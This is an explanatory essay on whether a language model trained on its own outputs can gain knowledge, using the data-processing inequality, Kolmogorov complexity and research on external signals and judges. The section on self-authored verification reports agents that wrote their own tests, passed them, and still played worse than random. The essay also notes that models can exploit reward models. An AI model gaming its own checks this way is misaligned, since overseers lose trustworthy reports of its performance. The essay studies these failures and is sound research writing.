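# Whether a model trained only on its own outputs can gain knowledge it lacked

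## The self-training loop and three meanings of knowledge

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers set those probabilities by training the program on very large collections of writing, most of it by people. In a self-training loop, the model generates outputs, some or all of them become training data, and the updated model generates again. This is attractive partly because experts who write or correct examples are expensive. Another reason is the concern that relying on human feedback could limit how much models improve. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that this feedback may stop being informative once a model reaches the level of the people who supervise it.

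Training on generated data has had mixed results so far. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) counts programs that reached olympiad level in geometry with the help of generated, machine-checked data among the successes. It counts models that lost variety and accuracy by repeatedly training on their own unchecked text among the failures. Whether a loop can give a model knowledge it lacked depends on what enters the loop and, more than it first seems, on what "lacked" means.

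### One round of the loop

We write π(y | x) for the probability that a model assigns to the response y after the prompt x. The model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. *Sampling* a response means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

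All these probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* a model means training it further on a chosen set of examples. An algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to make the responses in those examples more probable.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, write out a simple round of self-training:

1. Take a set of prompts and sample N responses to each from the base model, the model as it stands before the loop begins.
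2. Give every response a self-reward, a score that comes from the model itself. The simplest choice is the logarithm of the response's own probability.
3. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the prompts and the responses that survived.

Running the same steps again with the updated model turns the round into a loop.

Suppose that for one prompt the model gives answer A a probability of 0.3, gives answer B 0.2, and spreads the remaining half thinly over hundreds of other answers. With fifty samples and log-probability as the score, the scoring step selects A practically every time, and fine-tuning pushes A's probability from 0.3 towards 1. Every step of the round is the same whether A or B is correct, so the model improves in the first case and becomes more reliably wrong in the second.

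A checker can replace the self-reward. It is a fixed procedure, such as running a program, that determines whether an output is correct. If B is the only correct answer, about ten of the fifty samples pass, all of them B, and fine-tuning on them pushes the model towards B. Li and colleagues write the distribution of the passing outputs as proportional to π(y | x) · a(x, y), where a is 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. A response with probability zero therefore stays at zero however good the checker is, and a response with a tiny probability needs a great many samples to appear at all. Reinforcement learning, the other common way to use such a score, also learns from the failures. It raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

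Yang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a "closed-loop lifecycle", meaning that no person has to intervene while it runs, but they expressly allow outside teacher models and checkers. The argument about information needs a stricter definition, in which a loop is *closed* if everything after the start depends only on the model and on random numbers unrelated to the task. The round with the self-reward is closed, provided that the prompts also add no information about the task that the model lacks. The round with the checker may not be closed, because the checker's verdicts may add such information.

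Training on generated data can also mean training a weaker model on examples generated by a stronger one. The weaker model can then improve simply because the stronger model learned from a better training set, as dblalock remarks in a newsletter post on generated data.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits and calls the amount of uncertainty *entropy*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly one bit because heads and tails are equally likely. A coin with two heads has zero entropy because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, where the surprise of an outcome is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability. For the biased coin, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, but tails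 is rare, so the average is low.

*Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), measures, in bits, how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the toss of a fair coin, which has one bit of uncertainty, and Y a friend's report of it. If the friend saw the coin and always reports truthfully, the report removes the whole bit, so I(X;Y) = 1. If the friend reports the right side nine times in ten, the report removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. If the friend didn't see the coin and guesses, then however confident the report sounds, it removes no uncertainty, so I(X;Y) = 0.

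For a self-training loop, let X be what the task is about and Y the model's parameters. I(X;Y) then measures how much someone with unlimited time could find out about X by studying the parameters.

That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose the friend hides the result of the toss inside a puzzle that takes a year of computing to solve. The mutual information between puzzle and coin is still one bit, although nobody can learn the result today. A similar gap appears with facts that involve no chance. The factors of 1591 are fixed once someone has named the number, so their entropy is zero, even though a person who has to find them may still learn something by working them out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Shannon's theory an object that is not random contains no information.

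### Two intuitions that conflict

Intuitively, a closed system cannot learn about the world, because without new information it can only keep or lose what it already has. Under the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind this intuition, processing data cannot increase its mutual information with the source it came from. Huang and colleagues start by granting that self-training cannot create information the model does not already contain, and then ask why anyone should expect it to help.

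The other intuition comes from the mathematician, who starts with some axioms, receives no observations, and derives a theorem she did not know before. Finzi and colleagues cite both her and AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, as cases that the classical measures of information handle badly.

Psychologists have found the same tension in people. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, collects cases in which people learn without new input, by explaining something to themselves, running a thought experiment or drawing an inference. One of her examples comes from the language model GPT-4. When asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, it answered no, calculated 0.60 × 700 = 420, and corrected itself. Such learners gain new knowledge in one sense but no new information in another. Lombrozo explains this by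 proposing that thinking changes which representations a mind has ready for use. Roman and Arabic numerals can represent the same number, for example, but long addition is only practical with Arabic numerals.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses information theory to make a similar distinction, claiming that more computation can improve access to information without increasing the total. If that is right, the two intuitions are compatible, because the first is about the total and the second is about access. Which one applies to a given gap in a model's knowledge depends on the kind of gap.

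### What "the model does not know this" can mean

A model that answers a question wrongly may be in any of three situations, referred to from here on as *absent*, *implied* and *hidden*.

Knowledge is **absent** when nothing in the model bears on the fact. For example, if someone tosses a coin out of sight, the only way to find out how it landed is to look. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on reasoning under uncertainty, calls this empirical uncertainty.

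Much the same is true of arbitrary personal facts that a model has never read. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model that has not read the date cannot work it out. Even one mention may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

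A closed loop cannot supply facts the model lacks, as intuition first suggests. It can sample dates, score them by the model's own probabilities and fine-tune on the most probable one. The model then names one date consistently, but that date is no more likely to be right.

A fact is **implied** if it follows from what the model holds but nobody, including the model, has worked it out. *Logical Induction* uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who knows the definition of π can be quite unsure whether this is true, and can find out by calculating, without observing anything new about the world.

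Most formal theories of knowledge treat a person who knows some facts as knowing everything that follows from them, so anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls for a theory that allows for "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs". In an example the essay takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, because it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. Few can name the prime factors of 1591 when asked, although the two answers have the same content. The essay proposes describing a person's knowledge by the families of questions she has a method for answering in a reasonable time, rather than by the single sentences she knows. Multiplication and factoring are separate families, and a fast method for multiplying need not provide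 a fast method for factoring.

A closed loop can make progress with facts implied by what the model already knows. For example, a model that divides reliably can factor 1591 by trying primes in order until it reaches 37, check that 37 × 43 = 1591, and fine-tune on the result. It can then give the factors immediately. This adds no mutual information, because 1591 has only one prime factorization and so the factors never had any entropy, but for users, the model now answers a question it used to fail.

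Reasoning still has two limits. As far as anyone knows, factoring enormous numbers is hard for both people and ordinary computers, so a fact can be implied by what is already known and still be too hard to work out. Reasoning also depends on its premises. As Lombrozo points out, a valid deduction from false premises doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. A closed loop that starts from a mistaken rule can derive more mistakes from it and train on them.

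Knowledge is **hidden** when the model has the answer but rarely gives it. Neither intuition fits this case very well, because the model doesn't need an observation or a proof.

Models often seem to encode facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation (from "where did Oasis play their first gig?" to "which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately.

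When the models could write out intermediate steps first (called "thinking" in the field), they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. These facts fall between hidden and implied, because they are stored in the parameters but take computation to retrieve. Requiring four successes out of four makes the recall gap look wide. Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure is probably too high for facts in general. Still, a wrong answer from a large model is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

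A loop's effect on hidden knowledge depends first on how likely the model is to produce the right answer. If that probability is 0.01, a single sample will almost certainly miss the answer, but a hundred samples have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including it at least once. If the model can then pick it out of the hundred, fine-tuning can raise its probability from 0.01 towards 1. Huang and colleagues are referring to this process when they call self-improvement a computational rather than a statistical phenomenon.

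Occasionally producing the right answer is not a sign of hidden knowledge unless the model can also pick that answer out. For example, a model that spread its guesses evenly over 365 days would have about a 94% chance of naming a stranger's birthday at least once in 1,000 samples. It would still have no knowledge of that birthday, because no score it could compute would favour the right date over the others.

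*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of knowledge. It pairs each correct answer to a question with plausible wrong ones and measures knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which a score from the model ranks the correct answer higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the probe ranked answers better than the output probabilities did in all three open-weight models tested. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

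The probe must learn from about 2,000 other questions with marked answers, so a loop without marked answers could not train it. Those answers give the probe some outside information about what a correct answer looks like inside the model, but none about the particular fact being tested.

Gekhman and colleagues also drew 1,000 answers to every question. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. A loop that learns only from its own samples would in practice never receive such an answer as training data, even if the model could recognise it as correct.

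## The argument from the data-processing inequality

A model trained only on its own outputs cannot find out a stranger's birthday. The reason is the data-processing inequality, which applies to any process that works from a record of something and has no other access to the thing itself. The theorem is exact, but some of the conclusions researchers have drawn from it about self-training do not follow.

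### The theorem and its proof

Let X be a fact about the world and Y a record of it. Someone then produces Z from the record alone. Producing Z may involve calculation, guesswork or dice, but for anyone who already knows Y, learning X as well would not change the probabilities of the different values of Z. In symbols, P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | Y). Mathematicians call such a sequence a *Markov chain* and write it X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality states that in every Markov chain of this form

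I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

For example, suppose someone reports a coin toss to a friend who never saw the coin. Any message the friend produces from the report can't hold more information about the coin than the report did.

The proof needs one more quantity. I(X;Z | Y) is the number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about X, on average, for someone who already knows Y. It is never negative, because extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average. The *chain rule* of information theory allows us to count the information that Y and Z together hold about X in either order:

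I(X; Y, Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

In a Markov chain, Z adds nothing about X for someone who knows Y, so I(X;Z | Y) = 0. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | Z).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y), which completes the proof. That term is also the exact size of the loss, since it measures how much someone who had seen only Z could still learn about X from the original record. It is zero when the processing discards no information about X, as when the second friend writes out the report in another alphabet.

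### From the theorem to the loop

For a self-training loop, let X be the truth about the task, Z_t the model's parameters after t rounds, and D_t the text that this model generates for the next round of training. Li and colleagues treat the next model as a function of D_t and some random numbers, with no other source of information about X. That gives the chain

X → Z_t → D_t → Z_(t+1).

Applying the inequality along the chain gives I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;D_t) ≤ I(X;Z_t). This applies to every round, so no later model can contain more information about X than the base model, which contains no more than its original training data.

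This chain describes a successor trained from scratch on generated text. Many loops instead fine-tune the existing model, so the successor also depends directly on Z_t and can keep information that never appeared in the generated text. The middle term, I(X;D_t), is then no longer a limit. But the successor still comes entirely from Z_t and random numbers, so I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t) still holds. A loop that saves its earlier versions can recover information that a later version lost, but it can't gain any that the base model lacked.

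The bound also applies to each fact separately, because X can stand for any of them. A model trained in a closed loop therefore can't gain information about chemistry, even if it loses some about football.

If the training procedure also receives an outside signal, such as the result of an experiment, the loop is not closed, and the limit rises by the information that the signal adds.

Chance might seem to be another way to raise the limit. A language model samples its answers, after all, and a sample can be right where the model's favourite answer is wrong. Li and colleagues deal with this by collecting every random number in the procedure into a single variable R. It includes the starting values of the parameters, the noise in the training algorithm and the draws that pick each token. The chain becomes X → (D, R) → Z, and the chain rule gives

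I(X; D, R) = I(X;D) + I(X;R | D).

Random numbers that are independent of X make the last term zero, so the limit doesn't change. The inequality applies to an average over all possible states of the world and random draws, so a random draw can still happen to replace a wrong answer with the right one in a particular run. But nothing inside the loop identifies the runs in which this happens. Li and colleagues give random sampling a different role, which is to produce a varied pool of candidates from which an external signal can select.

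### Accuracy can rise while information falls

A small example shows what the inequality limits and what it leaves open. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. A model has read unreliable evidence about the toss, and its best guess is right 80% of the time. It correctly assigns that guess a probability of 0.8 and the other side 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of an 80/20 coin, 0.722 bits, so the model has 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the toss.

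If a successor is trained to always repeat one answer drawn from this model, that answer will differ from the model's best guess with probability 0.2. The successor is right 68% of the time, because in 64% of cases the guess was right and the draw kept it (0.8 × 0.8), and in 4% the guess was wrong and the draw flipped it (0.2 × 0.2). In another 16%, the draw replaced a right guess with a wrong answer. The successor holds 0.096 bits. The missing 0.182 bits are the loss term from the proof, which is what the original guess would still reveal to someone who had seen only the successor's answer. If another copying step flips the answer with the same probability, accuracy falls to 60.8% and information to 0.034 bits.

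In this version, accuracy and information fall together when the comparison starts from the base model's best guess. If the base model samples its answers instead, it gives that guess only 80% of the time, so its users also get the right answer 68% of the time. The base model and the successor are then equally accurate, although the base model's parameters hold almost three times as much information about the coin.

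If the base model always gave its best guess, it would be right 80% of the time instead of 68%. A closed loop can train a successor to do this almost perfectly by drawing 25 answers from the base model and using the majority answer as the training target. The majority differs from the best guess in fewer than one run in 2,000, so accuracy rises to almost 80% while the information stays at almost exactly 0.278 bits. This is a minimal case of sharpening, which moves a model's probability towards the outputs it already scores highest.

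With fewer samples, accuracy can rise while information falls. The majority answer from five draws matches the best guess about 94% of the time. A successor that keeps only this majority answer is right 76.5% of the time, compared with 68% for the sampling model, but it holds 0.214 bits of information instead of 0.278.

| Model | Accuracy | Information about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling its answers | 68% | 0.278 bits |
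| Base model, always giving its best guess | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| Base model, always giving the opposite of its best guess | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| Successor trained on one sample | 68% | 0.096 bits |
| Successor trained on the majority of five samples | 76.5% | 0.214 bits |
| Successor trained on the majority of 25 samples | just under 80% | just under 0.278 bits |

The inequality limits accuracy. A model computes its answer from its parameters, so the answer is one more step in the chain and also cannot hold more than 0.278 bits about the coin. An answer that was right 85% of the time would have to hold at least 0.39 bits. Therefore, no closed loop can exceed 80% accuracy on this coin, whatever its training method. The model holds zero bits about a stranger's birthday, so its accuracy there cannot exceed that of the best blind guess.

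How far a real model falls below its ceiling has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the inequality. For facts, the gap may be large, since Calderon and colleagues found that models encode many facts they fail to recall.

Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about performance that the theorem alone does not support, since it concerns only information. They write that a closed loop can in principle at best preserve its information, and that in practice finite samples, limited capacity and approximation errors lose some of it, "so performance degrades over iterations". They therefore call collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop. But performance depends both on how much information a model holds and on how well its answers use it. In the five-sample case, the loop improves the model's use of its information by enough to outweigh the information lost. If losses continue every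 round, accuracy must eventually fall, because the remaining information limits how accurate the model can be. The inequality does not estimate when that happens, or whether the losses in a particular loop are large enough to matter.

They also give an example from their own work, in which they trained a judge model to decide whether responses met a user's requirements. The judge had to infer those requirements from the conversation, and each new version learned from the previous version's verdicts. On an unchanged set of responses, the judge accepted fewer in every round and ended up rejecting nearly everything. Li and colleagues present this as the decline that the inequality predicts.

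That reading is doubtful, because the inequality gives no reason to expect a judge to become stricter rather than more lenient. A judge whose standard rises could also still rank the responses in the same order, and so may have lost very little information about their quality. The experiment is better evidence of drift, where a model's standard moves because nothing outside the loop keeps it fixed.

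### "Information gain" with another meaning

Some self-training research reports positive information gains in loops with no outside scorer, which seems to contradict the theorem. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a "learnable information gain" for each round. They fit a small language model to the previous round's questions and answers, then use it to compute the average surprise per token in the new round's text and in the previous round's. The gain is the difference between these two averages. If the small model fits the previous round's text exactly, the gain equals a measure of how far apart the two rounds' distributions are, plus the change in entropy between rounds.

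This quantity measures novelty, which need not have anything to do with the truth. If a round of random letters followed a round of ordinary prose, the gain would be very high, but the letters would hold no information about mathematics. The gain can therefore be positive while I(X;Z_t) stays constant or falls.

Wang and colleagues tried the measure on R-Zero, a method in which one part of the system writes questions and another answers them, with the most frequent answer used as the label. Over 15 rounds, the gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 before eventually declining. The inequality permits both a rise followed by a decline and an early rise in accuracy without new information about the right answers. The accuracy curve alone cannot show whether the information the model held or the information it used changed in a given round.

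### Facts that have no uncertainty

The argument requires X to be uncertain, as it has been so far. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of X, which is zero when X is a theorem or the factors of 1591. I(X;Z_t) is then zero both before and after the model finds a proof, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 and places no limit on what the model can prove.

The inequality gives no reason why a closed loop should fail to learn the 87,653rd digit of π, even if we treat the digit as uncertain for anyone who hasn't calculated it. If each of the ten digits has a probability of one tenth, the entropy is 3.32 bits. A model that holds a definition of π holds everything that determines the digit, so someone with unlimited time could recover all 3.32 bits from its parameters. The limit therefore already allows complete certainty, even if the model's current answer is a blind guess.

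When we apply the argument to a language model, we likewise have to describe several ways the truth could be and give each a probability, as with the two sides of the coin. X is often taken to be "the true distribution" of text or of correct answers. If that is one fixed distribution, its mutual information with anything is zero, and the inequality holds trivially.

### The version without probabilities

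*Kolmogorov complexity* measures the information in a single object without using probabilities. Zenil (2026) uses it alongside Shannon's measure in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them. A list of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such list has a description much shorter than itself.

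This measure has its own conservation law. Suppose a program f turns y into z. The shortest program for y, followed by f, prints z, and so

K(z) ≤ K(y) + K(f) + c,

where c is a small constant for joining the two programs. Now take a self-training loop that uses no random numbers. Anyone who has the base model, the loop's code and the number of rounds can reproduce the final model exactly, so its complexity cannot exceed the combined length of these three descriptions by more than a small constant. The number of rounds adds very little. Even for a million rounds, writing it down takes about 20 bits plus a small overhead.

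Random numbers complicate this, because a model with coin tosses for parameters would have a very high complexity K but no knowledge. A better measure is the model's information about a particular target x, defined as the number of bits by which having the model shortens the shortest program for x. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proved conservation results for this kind of information. Roughly, a fixed procedure cannot increase it by more than the length of the procedure's own program. Random numbers can add m bits only with a probability of about 2^−m, so the chance of gaining 20 bits about the target by luck is about one in a million.

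The allowance for program length matters in practice because a developer may write the rules of a game or a test for correct answers into the loop's code, which can then contain information about the task that the base model lacks. Such a loop is not closed under the strict definition.

A proof does not count as new information under Kolmogorov complexity either. A short program can list, one by one, all the theorems that follow from a set of axioms, so the whole list is barely more complex than the axioms. Like Shannon's measure, Kolmogorov's does not account for running time, so even a theorem that would take a thousand years to reach adds almost no information.

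### Zenil's claim that program search escapes the limit

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Zenil applied the data-processing inequality to a model that trains on its own samples, and concluded that such training cannot recover information the model has lost about the true distribution. This conclusion is correct, provided the true distribution is uncertain in the sense above.

The January version also claimed that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". Its argument was that a successor fitted to a finite number of samples misses some of the rarer outputs, so the entropy of the models' outputs falls from round to round. But output entropy can fall without any loss of competence. In the coin example, the model that always gives its best guess has an output entropy of zero, compared with 0.722 bits for the model that samples its answers, and it is right more often.

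Zenil's January text stated that these results do not prove that every form of recursive self-improvement collapses, and it exempted systems that work towards an independently defined goal. Later accounts omitted much of this. An essay on the Web Directions site quotes a blog post that presented the preprint as formal proof that recursive self-improvement in language models is "mathematically impossible", and objects that the assumptions behind the claim do not hold.

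For language models, the January version claimed that a system could get around the data-processing inequality by searching for short programs that explain its data. The idea is appealing because such a search seems to produce something new. Given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, it could find the rule "square the position" and predict 25, a number that appears nowhere in the data.

However, the search is a fixed procedure that takes in data and returns a program, so it is another step in the Markov chain and the theorem applies to it. The preference for short programs is the same whatever the truth is, so it carries no information about it. Many rules fit 1, 4, 9, 16 and continue differently, and the search would return the shortest even if a longer one were true. If short rules are often right, the preference still improves predictions from the same data, much as always giving the best guess improves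 answers about the coin.

By September 2026, Zenil had withdrawn the claim. The revised text lists it as one of two earlier formulations that were too strong, and states that a preference for short programs does not escape the data-processing inequality or Levin's results. It still recommends program search, but now because some methods can reach parts of the available information that others cannot when computing resources are limited.

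The other correction concerns loops that mix real data with generated text. The January version claimed that such a loop degenerates if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The revision points out that a shrinking share can still provide unlimited correction in total. In an idealised case where each successor matches the mixture exactly, a share α of real data multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the share is down to 1% after 99 rounds, but the remaining error is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100, or one hundredth of its original size, and it continues to fall.

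The revised paper's central claim about closed loops is narrower than the blog post's impossibility result and easier to defend. A successor that exactly reproduces its predecessor's distribution is no better than its predecessor. Any improvement requires a step that departs from reproduction and a criterion for telling good departures from bad ones. Zenil warns that if the same model makes the proposals and judges them, its score may rise because it agrees with itself more, rather than because it has become more competent.

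The majority vote in the coin example is a criterion of this kind, and it worked because the model's best guess was right more often than not. Suppose instead that misleading evidence had left the model with a best guess that was right only 20% of the time, while it still gave that guess a probability of 0.8. Its sampled answers would be right 32% of the time. Training on the majority vote would lower that to about 20%, and the model would give the same answer every time. Its information about the coin would be 0.278 bits before training and practically the same afterwards, as it was for the model that improved.

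## What counts as an external signal

A loop can rise above the base model's ceiling only if something besides the model and random numbers gets in. Li and colleagues call this an external signal, S, and define it by two properties. It influences which generated outputs the training keeps or reinforces, and the model's current output distribution does not determine it. The next model then depends on Z_t, S and some random numbers, so the chain becomes X → (Z_t, S) → Z_(t+1), and the data-processing inequality gives

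I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S | Z_t).

The last term is the information S provides about the truth beyond what the model already has, and the signal can add no more than this in one round.

The formula is stricter than the verbal definition. If dice rolls decide which outputs to keep, they meet the verbal definition because they influence the training and the model does not determine them, but they add zero bits under the formula.

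A reliable signal can also add little if it repeats information the model already has. The model whose best guess about a hidden coin is right 80% of the time has 0.278 bits of information about the coin. A witness who is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, has 0.278 bits too. The witness adds only 0.182 bits, because part of the testimony overlaps with what the model already has. A witness who reached the same conclusion from the same evidence as the model adds nothing.

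### People, prompts and documents

Human answers are the clearest external signal. Someone who looks at the coin and reports it truthfully supplies the 0.722 bits that the model lacked. Human preferences between two responses also add information, because a model can't work out what its users like by reasoning alone.

People are slow and expensive, so developers often collect a batch of their preferences, train a second model to predict them, and use this *reward model* in place of the people. The reward model R gains no new information after its labels are collected. However many rounds of training follow, no later model can hold more information about X than I(X;Z_0,R), the amount in the base model and the reward model together. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Schaul (2024) adds that the model being trained can learn to exploit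 a reward model, and that reward models perform poorly on outputs unlike their training data.

Many prompts contain outside information even without answers. "When did the bridge reopen after the flood?" implies that there was a flood and that the bridge closed. A collection of real users' questions shows what users care about, and an exam question suggests that a reasonably short solution exists, but randomly generated sums provide no information of these kinds.

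Prompts the model writes for itself add no information either. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study loops in which one model sets tasks, solves them and marks the solutions. They treat all three roles as ways of processing one source, the model's own parameters. To add new information, they recommend that the model write its tasks from outside documents.

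How much a document adds depends on how much it overlaps with what the model has already trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia gains little information from retrieving a Wikipedia article, although the article may help it with a fact it had stored but could not recall. Zenil and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that outside information doesn't have to be text and could also be an instrument reading or a failed experiment.

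### Judges from elsewhere and judges from the past

A judge is a model that scores another model's outputs. A judge from another developer has learned from partly different data and different human labels, so it may well have knowledge that the model being trained lacks. But large developers draw on much of the same public text, so their models may share mistakes as well as knowledge.

In an exploratory test, Zenil and colleagues asked 26 versions of open models to predict the next digit in sequences that followed simple rules, then isolated the part of each model's predictions that no weighting of those rules could explain. This leftover part correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. If this holds more widely, a judge from another developer shares less of the model's error but still shares some. The researchers chose this test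 after a first comparison found no family effect, and they warn that their fitting method may produce part of the correlation.

Systematic error matters more than random error. Li and colleagues had a judge mark 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of requirements. Only 24% of the responses got identical marks on every requirement all 16 times, yet training with this judge still worked, because random disagreements, unlike a systematic slant, average out over many examples. In another project, they trained a judge on correct solutions from a model that writes at length and incorrect ones from a terse model. The judge learned to reward length and style, and its training score kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced set of solutions stopped improving. The labels were correct and came from outside the judge, so an external signal does not guarantee that a model learns the intended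 thing from it.

Li and colleagues also count a frozen judge as external, because it does not change along with the model it grades. Suppose the frozen judge is the base model. In the coin example, a successor trained on a single sampled answer holds 0.096 bits and the base model holds 0.278, so the frozen copy can add 0.182 bits. By the per-round formula, this is an open loop, and the successor can return to 0.278 bits.

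The model's information about X can't rise above its starting level, because everything in the loop comes from Z_0 and random numbers, so I(X;Z_t) never exceeds I(X;Z_0). The same limit applies if the judge is a panel of earlier versions, or a model fine-tuned from the base model on its own verdicts, as long as every judge derives from Z_0 and no other information enters. A judge can therefore look external in every round even though the loop as a whole is closed. A signal S is external to the loop if it adds information about X beyond what Z_0 contains, meaning I(X;S | Z_0) > 0.

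A frozen copy is still useful because it protects the loop against losing what it had. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this protection can help, although the researchers stress a different lesson. In their experiment, language models wrote a program that plays an Atari video game, together with the tests for that program. The program could improve or get worse, but the models' parameters didn't change. Over ten rounds, an agent could rewrite both the program and the tests. The researchers scored the program separately, under conditions the agent never saw, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move.

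Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, 35 in total. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 scored worse than random play in the games. In Pong, six of the seven programs scored −21, the lowest possible score, and GPT-5.5's program lost despite getting full marks on the tests GPT-5.5 had written.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any procedure that accepts or rejects changes using only what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

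α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how differently the visible evidence is distributed in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%. The formula doesn't give the value of TV for a real agent, so on its own it cannot show that self-written tests are useless.

Guo and colleagues then added an audit outside the agent's control. It ran the new program and the current one on hidden games and returned only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. After a rejection, the agent went back to its previous program and tests. In Breakout, the final scores of all six models in this comparison rose, with Gemini 3 Flash going from 7.9 to 30.0. They conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal that the agent does not control.

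A smaller comparison in the same paper, with equal numbers of proposed changes, suggests that conclusion is too strong. Across four models, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden audit. It was 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the current version, so about four fifths of the gain did not require an outside signal. Agents in all three conditions reached similar peak scores, but the unprotected ones then overwrote their best programs. Keeping the current version protected against this loss, as a frozen copy would. The audit may still matter a good deal. In the main comparison, which did not equalise the number of proposals, Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.0 with the audit and 13.4 with the self-test rule. With three runs per condition and results that varied widely, it is hard to tell how much the outside signal itself contributed.

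### Counting the bits in a verdict

That audit sent the agent one yes-or-no verdict per round, so over ten rounds it could bring in at most ten bits. Most verdicts carry less than a bit, because a verdict that nobody doubted is no news. If an answer passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, the entropy of a coin with that bias. When p is 1%, this is 0.08 bits.

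If one answer in 10,000 is correct, each pass/fail verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average. A pass carries 13.3 bits but is rare, and a failure carries almost none because the model was nearly certain to fail. Ten thousand such verdicts on separate questions carry about 14.7 bits in total. If they all concern a single question with 10,000 equally likely candidates, exactly one of which is right, the total is 13.3 bits, because the remaining verdicts are predictable once one candidate has passed. A person who writes down the right answer provides the same 13.3 bits at once.

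This qualifies Li and colleagues' argument for coarse verdicts. They reason that a checker that accepts any correct answer uses no bits to distinguish between correct answers, whereas a reference answer uses log₂ M bits to specify one of M. With 1,000 equally good proofs, about ten bits of a reference proof are unrelated to correctness. That is true, but a verdict can carry close to one bit, as they claim, only if the model succeeds about half the time. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, ten superfluous bits are a minor drawback of being given a correct proof.

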